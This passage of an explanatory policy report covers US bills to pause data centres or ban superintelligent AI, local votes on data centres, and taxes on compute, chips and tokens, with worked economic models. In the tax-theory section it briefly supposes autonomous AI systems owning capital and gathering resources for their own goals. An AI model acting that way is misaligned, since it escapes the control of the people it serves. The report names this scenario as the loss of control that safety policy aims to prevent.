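$$\frac{10^{25}}{10^4 \times 4 \times 10^{14}} = 2.5 \times 10^6 \text{ seconds},$$

or about 29 days. Such a cluster might draw 15 megawatts, and companies already run far larger ones. Under the moratorium bill, its owner could go on training new frontier models there for years. Under the superintelligence bill, training would have to stop at once.

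The two bills also differ in who can end the pause. Congress would have to lift the moratorium on data centres. The pause on advanced AI would last until the new department was fully staffed and had set the required rules, so its length would depend heavily on the president. A president who opposed the pause could staff the department quickly and press it to write lenient rules, while one who favoured it could take years.

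After the pause, companies would submit their plans before developing an advanced system and get final approval before releasing it. The department could order them to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet or disable it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). People who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison. The sponsors also want a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as forced dissolution. The moratorium bill, by contrast, relies on inspections, subpoenas and the threat of withholding future permits, with no fines or prison terms.

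A fine does little to deter a company from violating a pause if it expects to make a fortune or, if things go badly, to leave nobody alive to enforce the fine. The prospect of prison may deter executives more, but prosecutors would need to detect the violation before the system did its damage.

Even a bill that addressed only safety would affect how much different companies earn. Companies with advanced models already on the market could keep selling them, while a rival that had trained a similar model but not released it would have to wait to sell it.

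### What local opponents have stopped

Local governments have moved much faster than Congress. In March 2026, Sanders's office counted more than 100 communities with moratoria on data centres and 12 states with proposals for statewide ones. The news site Heatmap, cited by Understanding AI, counted over 25 projects cancelled in 2025 after local opposition, with more than $50 billion of planned spending between them. About 40% of the projects that met sustained opposition were cancelled. Some of this investment will have moved elsewhere, so the cancellations reduced total construction by less than the full amount.

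On 3 November, voters in ten states considered 41 local measures on data centres, 21 of them in Ohio, and favoured new limits or requirements in 40. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement for public hearings before large industrial projects are approved. Across all the measures, 77% of voters opposed data centre development, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports that 76% of voters in Urbana and 77% in Hubbard, both in Ohio, supported outright bans.

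Headlines about states voting to ban data centres exaggerated the results. The National Law Review notes that many of the measures apply only to sites above a certain size, often 25 megawatts, or last only a limited time, such as 180 days. State law often protects projects that already have approval. Some measures are much stricter. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) describes one in Kansas that imposes a ten-year ban, unless voters reverse it, on data centres using more than 100,000 gallons of water a day.

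Local pauses on data centres give residents more power over what happens near their homes, which is a gain for fairness. Their effect on catastrophic risk is probably small while companies can still build in the next county. The effect would grow if large states adopted pauses too, because developers would find it harder to replace the lost sites.

### One coalition or several

Sanders hopes to unite people who fear extinction with those who fear for their jobs and those who do not want a data centre next door. These groups have sometimes worked together. In 2024 SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, endorsed a California AI safety bill that the governor later vetoed. In March 2026 about 200 people joined a protest in San Francisco that called on AI companies to agree to a conditional pause. Understanding AI calls it the largest AI safety protest in American history and reports that the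 organizers were delighted to have Sanders's support. Several current employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, have endorsed the superintelligence bill, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

The cooperation has limits. Brian Merchant, who writes about technology and labour, told Understanding AI that Sanders's talk of existential risk was "alienating among certain people on the labor left". Some on the left think companies exaggerate how fast AI is improving, while safety campaigners see that speed as the main reason for alarm. The two camps have also backed opposing candidates. In a North Carolina primary in March, the incumbent, Valerie Foushee, narrowly beat a challenger whom Sanders had endorsed. A political fund led by a prominent safety advocate had supported Foushee.

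They disagree about data centres too. Opponents most often cite water use, but some safety campaigners think this concern is greatly exaggerated, and Understanding AI agrees. The complaint about electricity is better founded, because utilities sometimes pass the cost of new power lines and plants on to all their customers. A company could resolve that complaint by paying for its own power supply, but this would not make its AI safer.

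Unions have had more success in bargaining with employers than in pursuing a common AI policy. Film and television writers, for example, won a rule in 2023 that studios cannot use AI to replace them. Merchant doubts that the head of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, could say clearly what AI policy it wants. This may be partly because its members have different interests. An actor may want fewer data centres, while an electrician may depend on building them. Under the moratorium, electricians would give up work now in return for better terms under a later law that Congress might never pass.

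Safety organizations are divided as well. The Alliance for Secure AI praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach" and did not endorse their ban.

Opposition to data centres crosses party lines. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, both oppose them. In a Heatmap survey from August 2026, 75% of Americans opposed data centres in their own communities. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of people in Ohio supported a temporary ban on building new ones. An NBC exit poll from the midterms found that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

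Only the Ohio question comes close to asking about a moratorium, and it covers one state, which has more than 200 data centres. People who oppose a data centre nearby may be happy with one farther away, and the exit poll's 56% could include voters who want more AI. The polls are good evidence of support for local limits, but much weaker evidence of support for a national halt until Congress has agreed on safety, jobs and the environment. They provide almost no evidence about support for banning superintelligence.

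The moratorium's supporters could also split once some of them get what they want. If Congress gave communities a veto over data centres and protected them from higher electricity bills, many local opponents might stop campaigning. Safety advocates and workers would then have to defend the rest of the moratorium with fewer allies.

### Objections and prospects

The main objection to both bills is that they would slow American companies while China continued. On the illustrative figures above, a two-year construction halt would set American firms back about nine months relative to a rival that kept building at the same pace, enough to erase a small lead. The export ban would also slow any rival that relied on American hardware, but not one that made its own. The moratorium bill quotes two heads of AI companies, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who both said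 in 2026 that they would support slowing AI development if others did the same.

Sanders replies that Ronald Reagan negotiated nuclear limits with the Soviet Union. The superintelligence bill would direct the government to seek international agreements, but the pause would not depend on them. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without such an agreement.

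The administration's objection is broader. Trump told the United Nations in September, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in." The Standard reports that one of Trump's executive orders also rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models, a requirement close to the one in both bills.

The midterms improved the bills' chances, but neither is likely to pass soon. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, but Trump has vowed to veto their legislation, according to WSVN's *Democrats win the US House and Senate*. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 votes in the Senate. Ballotpedia's *Democrats win U.S. House and Senate majorities* (2026) put the party at 54 or more Senate seats in an early count, so Democrats would need about a dozen Republican votes even if they all agreed. Their unity is doubtful, since only nine other House members sponsored the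 moratorium when it was introduced.

Congress has passed neither bill, and the superintelligence bill was still in committee in November. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Sanders and Casar want Democrats to make the ban on superintelligence a top priority. Restrictions on construction may come sooner from the states, where Trump has no veto. Mint's *US midterms 2026* (2026) reports that Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, has called for a pause on new data centres in the state until it adopts tougher rules.

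## Taxes on chips and computing power

Instead of banning new data centres, a government can make computing power more expensive by taxing it. Companies could still build data centres and train models, but they would probably do less of both, and the tax revenue could go to the workers and towns that lose out. "Compute tax" can mean several taxes that affect different decisions. A tax on chips that a company already owns raises money but gives the company little reason to switch them off. A tax on new chips or new data centres slows construction. A tax on training runs raises the cost of creating a powerful model, which is the step that most worries safety advocates. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists ten taxes on data centres and two on chips, but none explicitly on training runs.

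### Taxing data centres

In July 2026 Virginia introduced the first American tax on data centres' electricity use. Operators pay 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, even for power they generate themselves from wind or sunlight. According to National Law Review's *Virginia Legislature Approves Tax on Data Center Electricity Consumption*, the state will refund whatever it collects above $600 million a year, and the tax will expire in July 2028.

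At that rate the tax barely affects frontier training. The 15-megawatt cluster in the earlier example would use about 10 million kilowatt-hours in its 29-day run and owe about $115,000. If each of its 10,000 chips costs $2 an hour to rent, the run costs about $14 million, so the tax adds less than 1%. The refund would weaken the tax further as the industry grew. Operators together reach the $600 million limit at about 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year, and at twice that usage the refund would cut the effective rate to 0.55 cents per kilowatt-hour. National Law Review infers that Virginia wanted to balance its budget, not to discourage building. Legislators also kept a sales-tax exemption for data-centre equipment that saved operators $929 million in the 2023 fiscal year, according to Mondaq's *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax*.

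The tax does more for distribution, as its revenue is helping to lower health insurance rates for 200,000 Virginians. Yancey (2026), in *Taxes from data center electricity helps lower health insurance rates*, warns that this could give the state a financial interest in more data centres. The cap limits that incentive because growth beyond it brings in no extra money from this tax, but a legislature that came to depend on the money could raise the cap.

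Senator Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, wants a national tax on data centres. The committee's Democratic staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) describes a tax on operators' gross receipts (their total sales, before costs) at a low single-digit rate. Wyden would give priority to spending the money on people harmed by the spread of AI. Because some companies use their own data centres and so have no sales to tax, the largest operators would owe tax on at least a minimum amount, calculated from their costs plus a profit margin.

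*New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment* (Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson) points out that a small tax on sales can take a large share of profit. An operator with sales of $100 and costs of $90 makes $10, so a 4% tax takes 40% of its profit. If its costs are $98, the tax is twice its profit. The operators with the thinnest margins would lose the largest share of their profit, and they are not necessarily the ones that gain most from AI.

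The U.S. Senate's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (2026), which Senator Mark Warner of Virginia introduced in July, would instead end bonus depreciation for AI data centres. This tax break lets a company deduct the full cost of equipment from its taxable profit in the first year. If a company buys a chip for $100, pays 21% tax on its profits and has to spread the deduction evenly over five years, the delay costs it about $1.90 at an interest rate of 5%. This in effect makes the chip about 2% more expensive. Lautz and colleagues estimate that the bill would raise $29.9 billion over ten years, but that it would lose money from 2034 as companies claimed the postponed deductions. The bill exempts buildings with a high environmental rating, which is unrelated to how dangerous the models inside are.

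Neither federal plan would slow AI much. Wyden's staff intend this, and write that their proposals "will not end data center development".

### Taxing chips and training runs

The US government's recent charges on AI chips apply to trade, not to chips that American companies use for training at home. In 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from selling AI chips to China. The Tax Policy Center calls this effectively an export tax, and apparently an unconstitutional one. In January 2026, the Trump administration added a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips that companies import for customers outside the United States. That same week, it eased licensing for chip exports to China, according to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). Both charges bring in income from sales that the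 government had restricted for security reasons, which gives it a financial incentive to allow them.

A tax on training runs is still only an idea. Sammet and Wale (2023), in *Data Taxation*, proposed one to slow progress towards AI with general abilities like a human's, and to pay for safety research or a basic income. With no tax-free allowance, their formula is

$$\text{tax} = kPD,$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model), $D$ is the amount of training data in bytes, and $k$ sets the rate. The number of computing operations in a training run is roughly proportional to parameters times data, so this is close to a tax on training compute. Suppose $k$ is high enough to charge $1 billion for a model with 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of text. A skin-cancer detector with 800,000 parameters and 7.2 gigabytes of images would then owe 73 cents. The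 formula also counts earlier training, so a company could not stay within an allowance by splitting a long run into short ones.

In *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, the AI commentator Zvi would make the tax on a training run rise faster than the run's size. If the tax rose with the square of the size, for example, it would be four times as high for a run twice as large. Small models for everyday use would stay cheap.

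One reader of *Data Taxation* objected that the first company to reach a new level of capability creates most of the new danger, and that a company that later trains a similar model adds much less. The risk therefore does not grow in proportion to the amount of training, as pollution does with the number of cars. If the first run does $10 billion of expected harm and each of five later runs does $0.5 billion, the average is about $2.1 billion. A tax at that rate would undercharge the first company by $7.9 billion and overcharge each follower by $1.6 billion. The reader suggested taxing only models that are close to the current leader in size or larger, but thought that requiring a permit would be simpler still because perhaps five companies are in serious contention.

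The objection is strongest for dangers that appear as soon as someone builds a new kind of system. It is weaker for misuse, because a careless follower may release a capability that the leader had restricted. As algorithms improve, the follower also needs less computing power to build an equally dangerous system, and so pays less tax.

### Why public finance spares productive capital

Korinek and Lockwood formally set out a different objection to a compute tax meant mainly to raise revenue. Chips are capital, meaning goods companies use to produce other things. As long as people consume most of what the economy produces, taxing consumption is a better way to raise money than taxing the ordinary return on capital.

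Someone who has $100 and can earn 5% a year can spend $100 now or $265 in 20 years. A 30% tax on investment income cuts the later amount to $199. A 25% sales tax leaves them able to buy $80 worth of goods now or $212 worth later, so waiting still multiplies their purchases by 2.65. The tax on investment income therefore discourages saving and investment, including investment in chips, while the sales tax does not. Korinek and Lockwood prove that in their model a government can replace any tax on the ordinary return to capital with a higher consumption tax, adjust the tax on wages, and leave nobody worse off. The proof assumes that people can borrow freely and that differences in their earning ability never change. Some tax on capital becomes worthwhile if evasion limits how much a government can raise by taxing consumption.

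The same model gives a formula for how little wage taxes could raise as the labour share falls. As a share of output, the most they can raise is

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{1+\varepsilon(1-\alpha)},$$

where $\alpha$ is capital's share of income and $\varepsilon$ is the percentage by which people work more when their take-home pay rises by 1%. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, the ceiling is 46% of output when capital's share is 0.4, and 18% when it is 0.8. American governments now collect about 25% of GDP. In the second case, even the wage tax that raised the most money, at a rate of 91%, could not pay for today's government. A consumption tax of about 37.5% could, on Korinek and Lockwood's rough figures. These are shares of output, though, and AI might make output so large that a wage tax raised more dollars than it does now.

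### If AI systems absorb what they produce

The argument for taxing consumption fails if people no longer do most of the consuming. In Korinek and Lockwood's second stage, an autonomous AI system owns all the capital and spends part of its output on its own goals, and a sales tax cannot reach that spending. People live on what the government takes from the system's capital, but taking more now leaves less capital to grow.

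Suppose the government takes a share $\tau$ of the capital each year. What people can consume is then proportional to $\tau$ in the first year, and to $\tau(1-\tau)^t$ times the untaxed growth after $t$ years. Let $\beta$ be the weight people give to next year's wellbeing relative to this year's, and let wellbeing rise with the logarithm of consumption. Adding up all the years, the government should choose $\tau$ to maximize

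$$\frac{\ln \tau}{1-\beta} + \frac{\beta \ln(1-\tau)}{(1-\beta)^2}.$$

The best tax rate is $\tau = 1-\beta$, or 4% if $\beta$ is 0.96. A low rate is better because it lets the capital keep growing. Suppose the capital would grow by 20% a year without the tax. For every 100 units of initial capital, a 4% tax gives people 4.8 units in the first year, and their yearly payment then grows by about 15% a year. A 20% tax gives them 24 units in the first year, but the capital and the payments then shrink by 4% a year. After about nine years, the lower tax would give them more each year. The exact rate depends on how wellbeing responds to consumption. If people are less willing to delay consumption, Korinek and Lockwood get about 11%.

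The table gives their advice on the main AI taxes. The first stage is the period when wages matter less but people still consume most output.

| Tax on | Economic equivalent | When to use it | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Tax on capital | Mainly second stage | Exempt AI development; tax autonomous AI systems |
| Robots | Tax on capital | Mainly second stage | Tax only robots that autonomous AI systems own |
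| Tokens | Tax on consumption | First stage | Exempt businesses |
| Robot services | Tax on consumption | First stage | Charge when the customer receives the service |
| Digital services | Tax on consumption | First stage | Collect through existing sales or value-added taxes |

It would be odd for a safety advocate to wait for the second stage, because one way to reach it is for AI systems to gather resources for their own purposes. That is close to the loss of control that safety policy is meant to prevent. The model also assumes that the government can still collect its 4% tax when the taxpayer owns the whole economy. This is more plausible if a few extremely rich people own the AI and reinvest nearly everything it earns, a case that Korinek and Lockwood also have in mind.

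### Adding the chance of a catastrophe

Their advice to exempt AI development conflicts with a safety tax, which would fall on development first. But their model leaves out catastrophe, their argument against taxing capital is about raising revenue, and they accept corrective taxes in principle. A government could therefore take their advice to raise revenue from consumption and still tax frontier training to correct for the risk of catastrophe.

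The corrective tax rate depends on a probability that nobody knows. Suppose a training run costs $1 billion and a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion. If the run has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing one, the expected harm is $1 billion and the tax should be 100%. If the chance is 1 in a million, the tax should be 10%, and if it is 1 in 10,000, the tax should be 1,000%.

Exempting development while taxing other computing could also make matters worse. A company with 100 chips might use half for training and rent out the rest. A tax on the rented half would make training relatively more attractive, so the company might move some of those chips to training. The effect would be smaller if the tax also reduced what future models could earn.

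In the second stage, a risk of catastrophe raises the best tax rate even if the tax does not improve safety. Suppose each year brings a 1% chance of a catastrophe that no tax can prevent. People should then give next year a weight of 0.96 × 0.99, or about 0.95, instead of 0.96, and the best rate rises from 4% to about 5%. The higher tax only lets people consume a little more before a catastrophe might occur. If slower growth of AI capital did reduce the risk, the best rate would be higher still.

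### Expensive compute and safety research

Companies also need computing power to make their models safe, so a compute tax could backfire. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study a race in which each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning is its share of the total performance. In a disaster nobody gets the prize. The odds that a developer avoids causing one are proportional to

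$$\frac{X_s^{\,a}}{X_p^{\,\theta b}},$$

where $X_s$ and $X_p$ are the compute it spends on safety and on performance. The exponents $a$ and $b$ measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more compute, and $\theta$ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

If the developers are identical, a higher price for compute makes disaster less likely only when $\theta b$ is greater than $a$. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are both 0.5, the odds of avoiding disaster are 9 to 1 (a 90% chance), and a price rise halves both kinds of spending. If $\theta$ is 2, the odds improve by 41% and the chance of avoiding disaster rises to 92.7%. If $\theta$ is 0.5, the odds worsen by 16% and the chance falls to 88.3%. A tax therefore helps if more powerful systems are much harder to make safe, but hurts if the main obstacle to safety is a shortage of compute for safety research. The condition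 is the same whether every developer can cause a disaster or only the winner can.

Jensen and colleagues do not estimate $\theta$. They cite a 2022 finding that language models become more helpful and more harmless at similar rates as they grow, which suggests that the conflict can be mild. But teaching a chatbot to avoid harmful answers is probably much easier than keeping control of a system more capable than its makers. The results come from solving the model numerically at many chosen settings, not from a mathematical proof. The model also doesn't let developers enter or leave the race, whereas a real tax might push out a weak competitor and ease the pressure on the rest.

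In theory, refunding the tax on compute used for safety research would avoid the harmful case, because when $\theta$ is positive in the formula, using less compute for performance always improves the odds as long as spending on safety does not fall. But the same chips serve both purposes, and companies would have a strong incentive to describe ordinary research as safety work.

In this model, a subsidy can be safer than a tax. If it makes compute so cheap for one developer that rivals cannot keep up, that developer can win without cutting corners on safety, and the chance of disaster falls towards zero. A small subsidy, however, may make the race more dangerous. The result also assumes that the winner gains nothing from improving its system further. Even if the result holds, the government would be paying to create a monopoly, which would conflict with the goal of spreading AI's gains.

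### How long a tax delays AI

Suppose a company has a fixed budget for computing power and the government imposes a 30% tax. The company can now buy only 1/1.3, or 77%, of what it could before. Better algorithms will eventually make up the difference. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that speed the company catches up with where it would have been on the day the tax began after

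$$\frac{\ln 1.3}{\ln 6} = 0.146 \text{ years},$$

or about 53 days. From then on it stays 53 days behind the path it would have followed without the tax.

The delay may be getting shorter. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to the research probably explains most of the increase. If algorithms alone now improve twice as fast as Ho and colleagues estimated, they become 36 times as efficient in a year. The table shows the delay in days.

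| Tax rate | Threefold progress a year | Sixfold | 36-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32 | 19 | 10 |
| 30% | 87 | 53 | 27 |
| 100% | 230 | 141 | 71 |
| 1,000% | 797 | 488 | 244 |

A constant tax delays progress once but does not keep slowing it. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, holding a company to half its previous speed would require a tax of 145% after one year and 500% after two. On Bostrom's figures for the lives that superintelligence might save, even a 53-day delay is worthwhile for people now alive only if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.11 percentage points. Testers could use 53 days well if the delay came just before a dangerous release, but a general tax does not control when it comes.

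The calculation may understate the effect, because researchers need computing power to discover better algorithms. Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) concludes that algorithmic progress has contributed more than anything else to recent gains in capability, but calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Suppose the 30% tax led companies to run fewer experiments and so slowed algorithmic progress by 10%. After five years they would be nearly eight months behind, and the gap would keep growing. The tax would have this effect only if it covered experiments as well as large training runs. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, so a tax only on training runs of that size or larger would have missed them.

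The delay could also be shorter than 53 days if the chipmaker absorbed part of the tax. A 30% tax on a $40,000 chip is $12,000. If the chipmaker absorbed half of that by cutting its price, the buyer's cost would rise by only 15% and the delay would be about 28 days. The chipmaker's shareholders would then bear much of the tax. If chipmakers earn monopoly profits, Korinek and Lockwood favour taxing those profits directly, as economic rents.

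### How much money it could raise

The largest technology companies will spend roughly $700 billion on data centres in 2026, according to the Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff. If the companies kept their total budgets fixed, a 30% tax on all of this spending would raise about $160 billion, or some $470 per American. If they bought just as much as before, the tax would raise $210 billion but cause no delay. Either sum could pay for a lot of retraining but would fall far short of funding a basic income.

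Revenue from a tax on training compute might not last, because the tax base shrinks as training becomes more efficient, Gordon and Patel point out in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*. They would rather tax all capital income more heavily, since much of AI's profit is likely to go there. They cite a study of several scenarios in which AI reduces federal debt most when it replaces workers and the gains go to the rich. Even then, debt keeps rising as a share of GDP because the government taxes capital income lightly. If it taxed those gains at ordinary rates, debt would fall below its present share. However, a broad tax on capital income would not specifically discourage dangerous training.

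### The case against, and the replies

The economist Brian Albrecht rejects compute taxes outright in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026). He argues that taxing computing power makes drug discovery, weather forecasting, fraud detection and many other uses more expensive. Workers would bear much of the tax through lower wages, because investors can put their money elsewhere. Albrecht also doubts that a legislature could define taxable compute, since similar chips train language models and render video games. If cheaper chips and new uses for AI benefit people who never paid for them, the right policy might even be a subsidy.

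On the other side, Albrecht quotes the Nobel laureate Simon Johnson, who told the *Wall Street Journal* that a compute tax is a "sensible policy lever to slow down automation". Johnson wants to protect jobs, which calls for taxing the computing power that employers use to run AI, whereas a safety tax should fall mainly on frontier training. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, opposes the tax even as a way to protect jobs. ITIF expects automation to lower prices and create more work than it destroys, and would spend on worker training and unemployment insurance instead of slowing AI.

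Albrecht's arguments against a compute tax meant only to raise revenue are persuasive. They are much weaker against a corrective tax on frontier training, because Albrecht judges taxes by how much they reduce output and distrusts claims about external harms in general. Someone who accepts even a small chance of catastrophe would have to weigh that risk against the lost output. Defining what to tax would still be a problem, though a tax limited to very large training runs would at least exclude video games.

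The blog Bayesian Investor defends a temporary compute tax on other grounds, as a way to help the government through a budget crisis if AI suddenly replaced many workers. Its plan first adds a 30% value-added tax, a 2% land tax and a 35% corporate tax, which still leaves a gap of a trillion dollars. Data centres take years to move, so a compute tax could help fill the gap for a while. But such a tax works best when nobody expects it, because companies that foresaw it could build elsewhere or build less. The tax would also delay AI only slightly, because most of the chips would already be in place.

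Taxes have one political advantage over the pauses and licences in Sanders's bills. Faivre and Cen note that Congress can pass major tax laws through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. The new Democratic majorities could use it for a plan like Wyden's in 2027, although Trump could veto it. Reconciliation is for measures that change the budget, and senators can challenge a provision whose effect on revenue is merely incidental. A tax high enough to stop dangerous training altogether would raise almost nothing, so it might not qualify.

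## Taxes on tokens and AI services

A compute tax makes AI more expensive to build and run, while a token tax applies only when somebody uses a finished model. Casar pointed out in The American Prospect in May 2026 that AI companies already count tokens, the small units of text or other data that models read and write, to bill their larger customers. A token tax would also raise money from companies that make no profit. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are unprofitable.

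### From the meter to the treasury

*Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) describes in detail how a government could collect a token tax. The provider would pay a percentage of the customer's bill to the country where the customer is. If someone in Greece buys $1 of tokens and the Greek rate is 10%, the provider owes Greece 10 cents, even if its data centre is in Texas. Providers with revenue below a threshold would owe nothing.

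A provider could cheat by reporting too few tokens. The same sentence can be split into tokens in several valid ways, so the provider could bill the customer for a longer count and report a shorter one to the tax office. It could also secretly run a cheaper model than the one it names, or leave reasoning tokens that the customer never sees out of its report.

To catch this, the cloud company that runs the model would check the provider's report against its own logs, without looking inside the model. If it could not verify the count, it would assume a standard number of tokens per request, based on the average for that type of model. If the average is 2,000 tokens and the model handles a million requests, the provider owes tax on 2 billion tokens, whatever it reported. The idea comes from Norway, which taxes oil companies on an official price instead of the price they report. The standard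 number would vary by language, because the same sentence takes more tokens in some languages than in others. If this method also failed, outside auditors would inspect how the model generates its output. Companies are likely to resist that to protect their trade secrets.

Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that the first two checks are unsolved research problems, so a government that started today would need the intrusive third one. They suggest developing watermarks that reveal how many tokens a model produced, and sealed areas on chips that can prove what software the chips ran. If one company owns both the cloud and the model, as Google does, they would give that company the same duties, so it would check its own tax return.

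Much of this machinery is needed only if the tax depends on the number of tokens. If the tax is a percentage of the bill, the tax office can examine sales records, as it does for any sales tax. Token counts would still help in taxing AI that a company gives away or bundles with other products.

Irwin and colleagues would exempt sales to other businesses from the token tax, following Korinek and Lockwood's case for taxing consumption. In a Brookings article, the two economists warn that taxing business purchases would have cascading effects, because the tax becomes part of the cost of whatever the business sells. But the exemption would leave much of the AI that threatens jobs untaxed. A bank that replaced its call centre with a chatbot would owe nothing on the tokens, while a student who paid for help with an essay would owe the tax. One reason Irwin and colleagues give for a token tax is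 to stop the tax system from favouring machines over workers, but with this exemption it could hardly do that.

They have no solution yet for companies that download an open model and run it on their own computers, because no sale takes place and no cloud company sees the tokens. They propose research on an international registry of advanced chips and on hardware that can report how its owner uses it. A registry could improve safety, since it would show who has enough chips to train a frontier model, but a government could set one up without taxing tokens.

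### Whether to start now or wait

Irwin and colleagues accept evidence that inventive companies move to places with lower taxes, so they would phase the tax in only once AI profits become very large. They respond similarly to an objection based on the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in the nineteenth century that more efficient steam engines increased coal use by making steam power cheaper. If cheaper AI spreads in the same way, a tax could hold back its benefits, so they would wait to impose it until AI was transforming the economy.

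Waiting conflicts with another of their arguments. They warn that a government that no longer depends on taxing workers loses its reason to look after them, as has happened in some oil states, so legislatures should act early. A law passed now with a later start date could address both concerns, if future legislatures kept it. The underlying danger would remain, because a government funded by token taxes would depend on AI companies instead of workers.

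They also expect the administrative costs to be tiny compared with the wage taxes that governments might lose, though they estimate neither amount.

### Casar's bill

On 6 August 2026, Casar introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) in the House, which would tax tokens. A large AI company would pay 2% of the market value of its tokens or 3% of its AI revenue, whichever is more, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). In an interview excerpted in *NY Times* (TaxProf Blog), Casar said that using both measures would prevent companies from avoiding the tax by redefining tokens.

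For most sales, this is in effect a tax on revenue. A company that sells tokens at their market value of $100 million would owe $2 million under the token measure and $3 million under the revenue measure, so it pays $3 million. The token measure applies only when the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the revenue, perhaps because the company gives many away. A company with $200 million of tokens and $100 million of revenue would owe $4 million.

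These rates apply while unemployment is 5% or lower, and they rise when it is higher. PRIA's summary of the bill, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, specifies U-4, an official measure that also counts people who have stopped looking for work because they think there is none. The formula applies whatever the cause of unemployment, so an ordinary recession would also raise the tax on AI. All the revenue would go to a trust fund, mainly for grants to create jobs in areas such as housing and child care.

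*Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) presents the tax as helping to offset the tax break that companies get when they automate a job, but a 3% rate would offset very little of it. An American employer pays payroll tax of 7.65% on most wages, or $4,590 on a salary of $60,000. If AI costing $10,000 a year replaced that worker, the token tax would add $300. Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, has proposed a 10% rate, which would add $1,000. Matching the payroll tax would require a rate of about 46%.

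The revenue might also fall well short of what governments lose. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* cites a Windfall Trust report in which job losses cut developed countries' tax revenue by 15% in the worst case. In the United States, where governments collect about 25% of GDP, that would be 3.75% of GDP. A 3% tax on AI sales could replace it only if those sales were 125% of GDP, and a 10% tax only if they were 37.5%. According to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, Gordon and Patel expect a specific tax on AI to slow adoption without raising enough to deal with the national debt. Casar responds that revenue would grow with the use of AI, and that corporate profits might have nothing to do with AI.

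The bill went to two House committees. PRIA lists three cosponsors and no votes. Like Sanders's bills, it will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first.

### Steyer's plan and Amodei's percentage

Tom Steyer proposed a state token tax in May 2026 as part of his campaign for governor of California. Common Dreams reports that technology companies would pay "a fraction of a cent for every unit of data processed". The money would go into a Golden State Sovereign Wealth Fund, partly to pay for jobs for people displaced by AI. The proposal was not a bill before the state legislature.

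The effect of taxing each token a fraction of a cent would depend heavily on the fraction. If a million tokens cost $10, one token costs a thousandth of a cent, so a tax of a tenth of a cent per token would be 100 times the price. A 3% tax would be 0.00003 cents per token.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested in an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that each time someone uses a model and the company makes money, "perhaps 3%" of the revenue would go to the government for redistribution. He acknowledged that this was against his own economic interest. Axios adds that the tax could raise trillions of dollars if AI advances as fast as Amodei expects. To raise $1 trillion in a year at 3%, AI companies would need revenue of about $33 trillion, roughly what the whole American economy produces in a year.

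Amodei's suggestion was not a bill either, although Casar's bill would tax revenue at the same rate. Bloomberg Law reports that Amodei has since called for a universal basic income if AI permanently displaces many workers, funded by taxes on "relevant companies" or higher taxes on capital gains. In June 2026 Anthropic published proposals for three levels of unemployment: 5%, 10% and an unspecified "unprecedented" level. Unemployment was then 4.3%, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic suggested options such as a basic income and shared ownership for the worst case, and made separate proposals for safety.

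### A fixed charge or a share of the price

Steyer and the investor Mark Cuban proposed a fixed charge per unit, while Amodei proposed a percentage of revenue. If prices fall quickly, the two taxes soon become very different. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. This estimate doesn't measure the change in price per token, since a better model may also need fewer tokens, so the prices below are invented.

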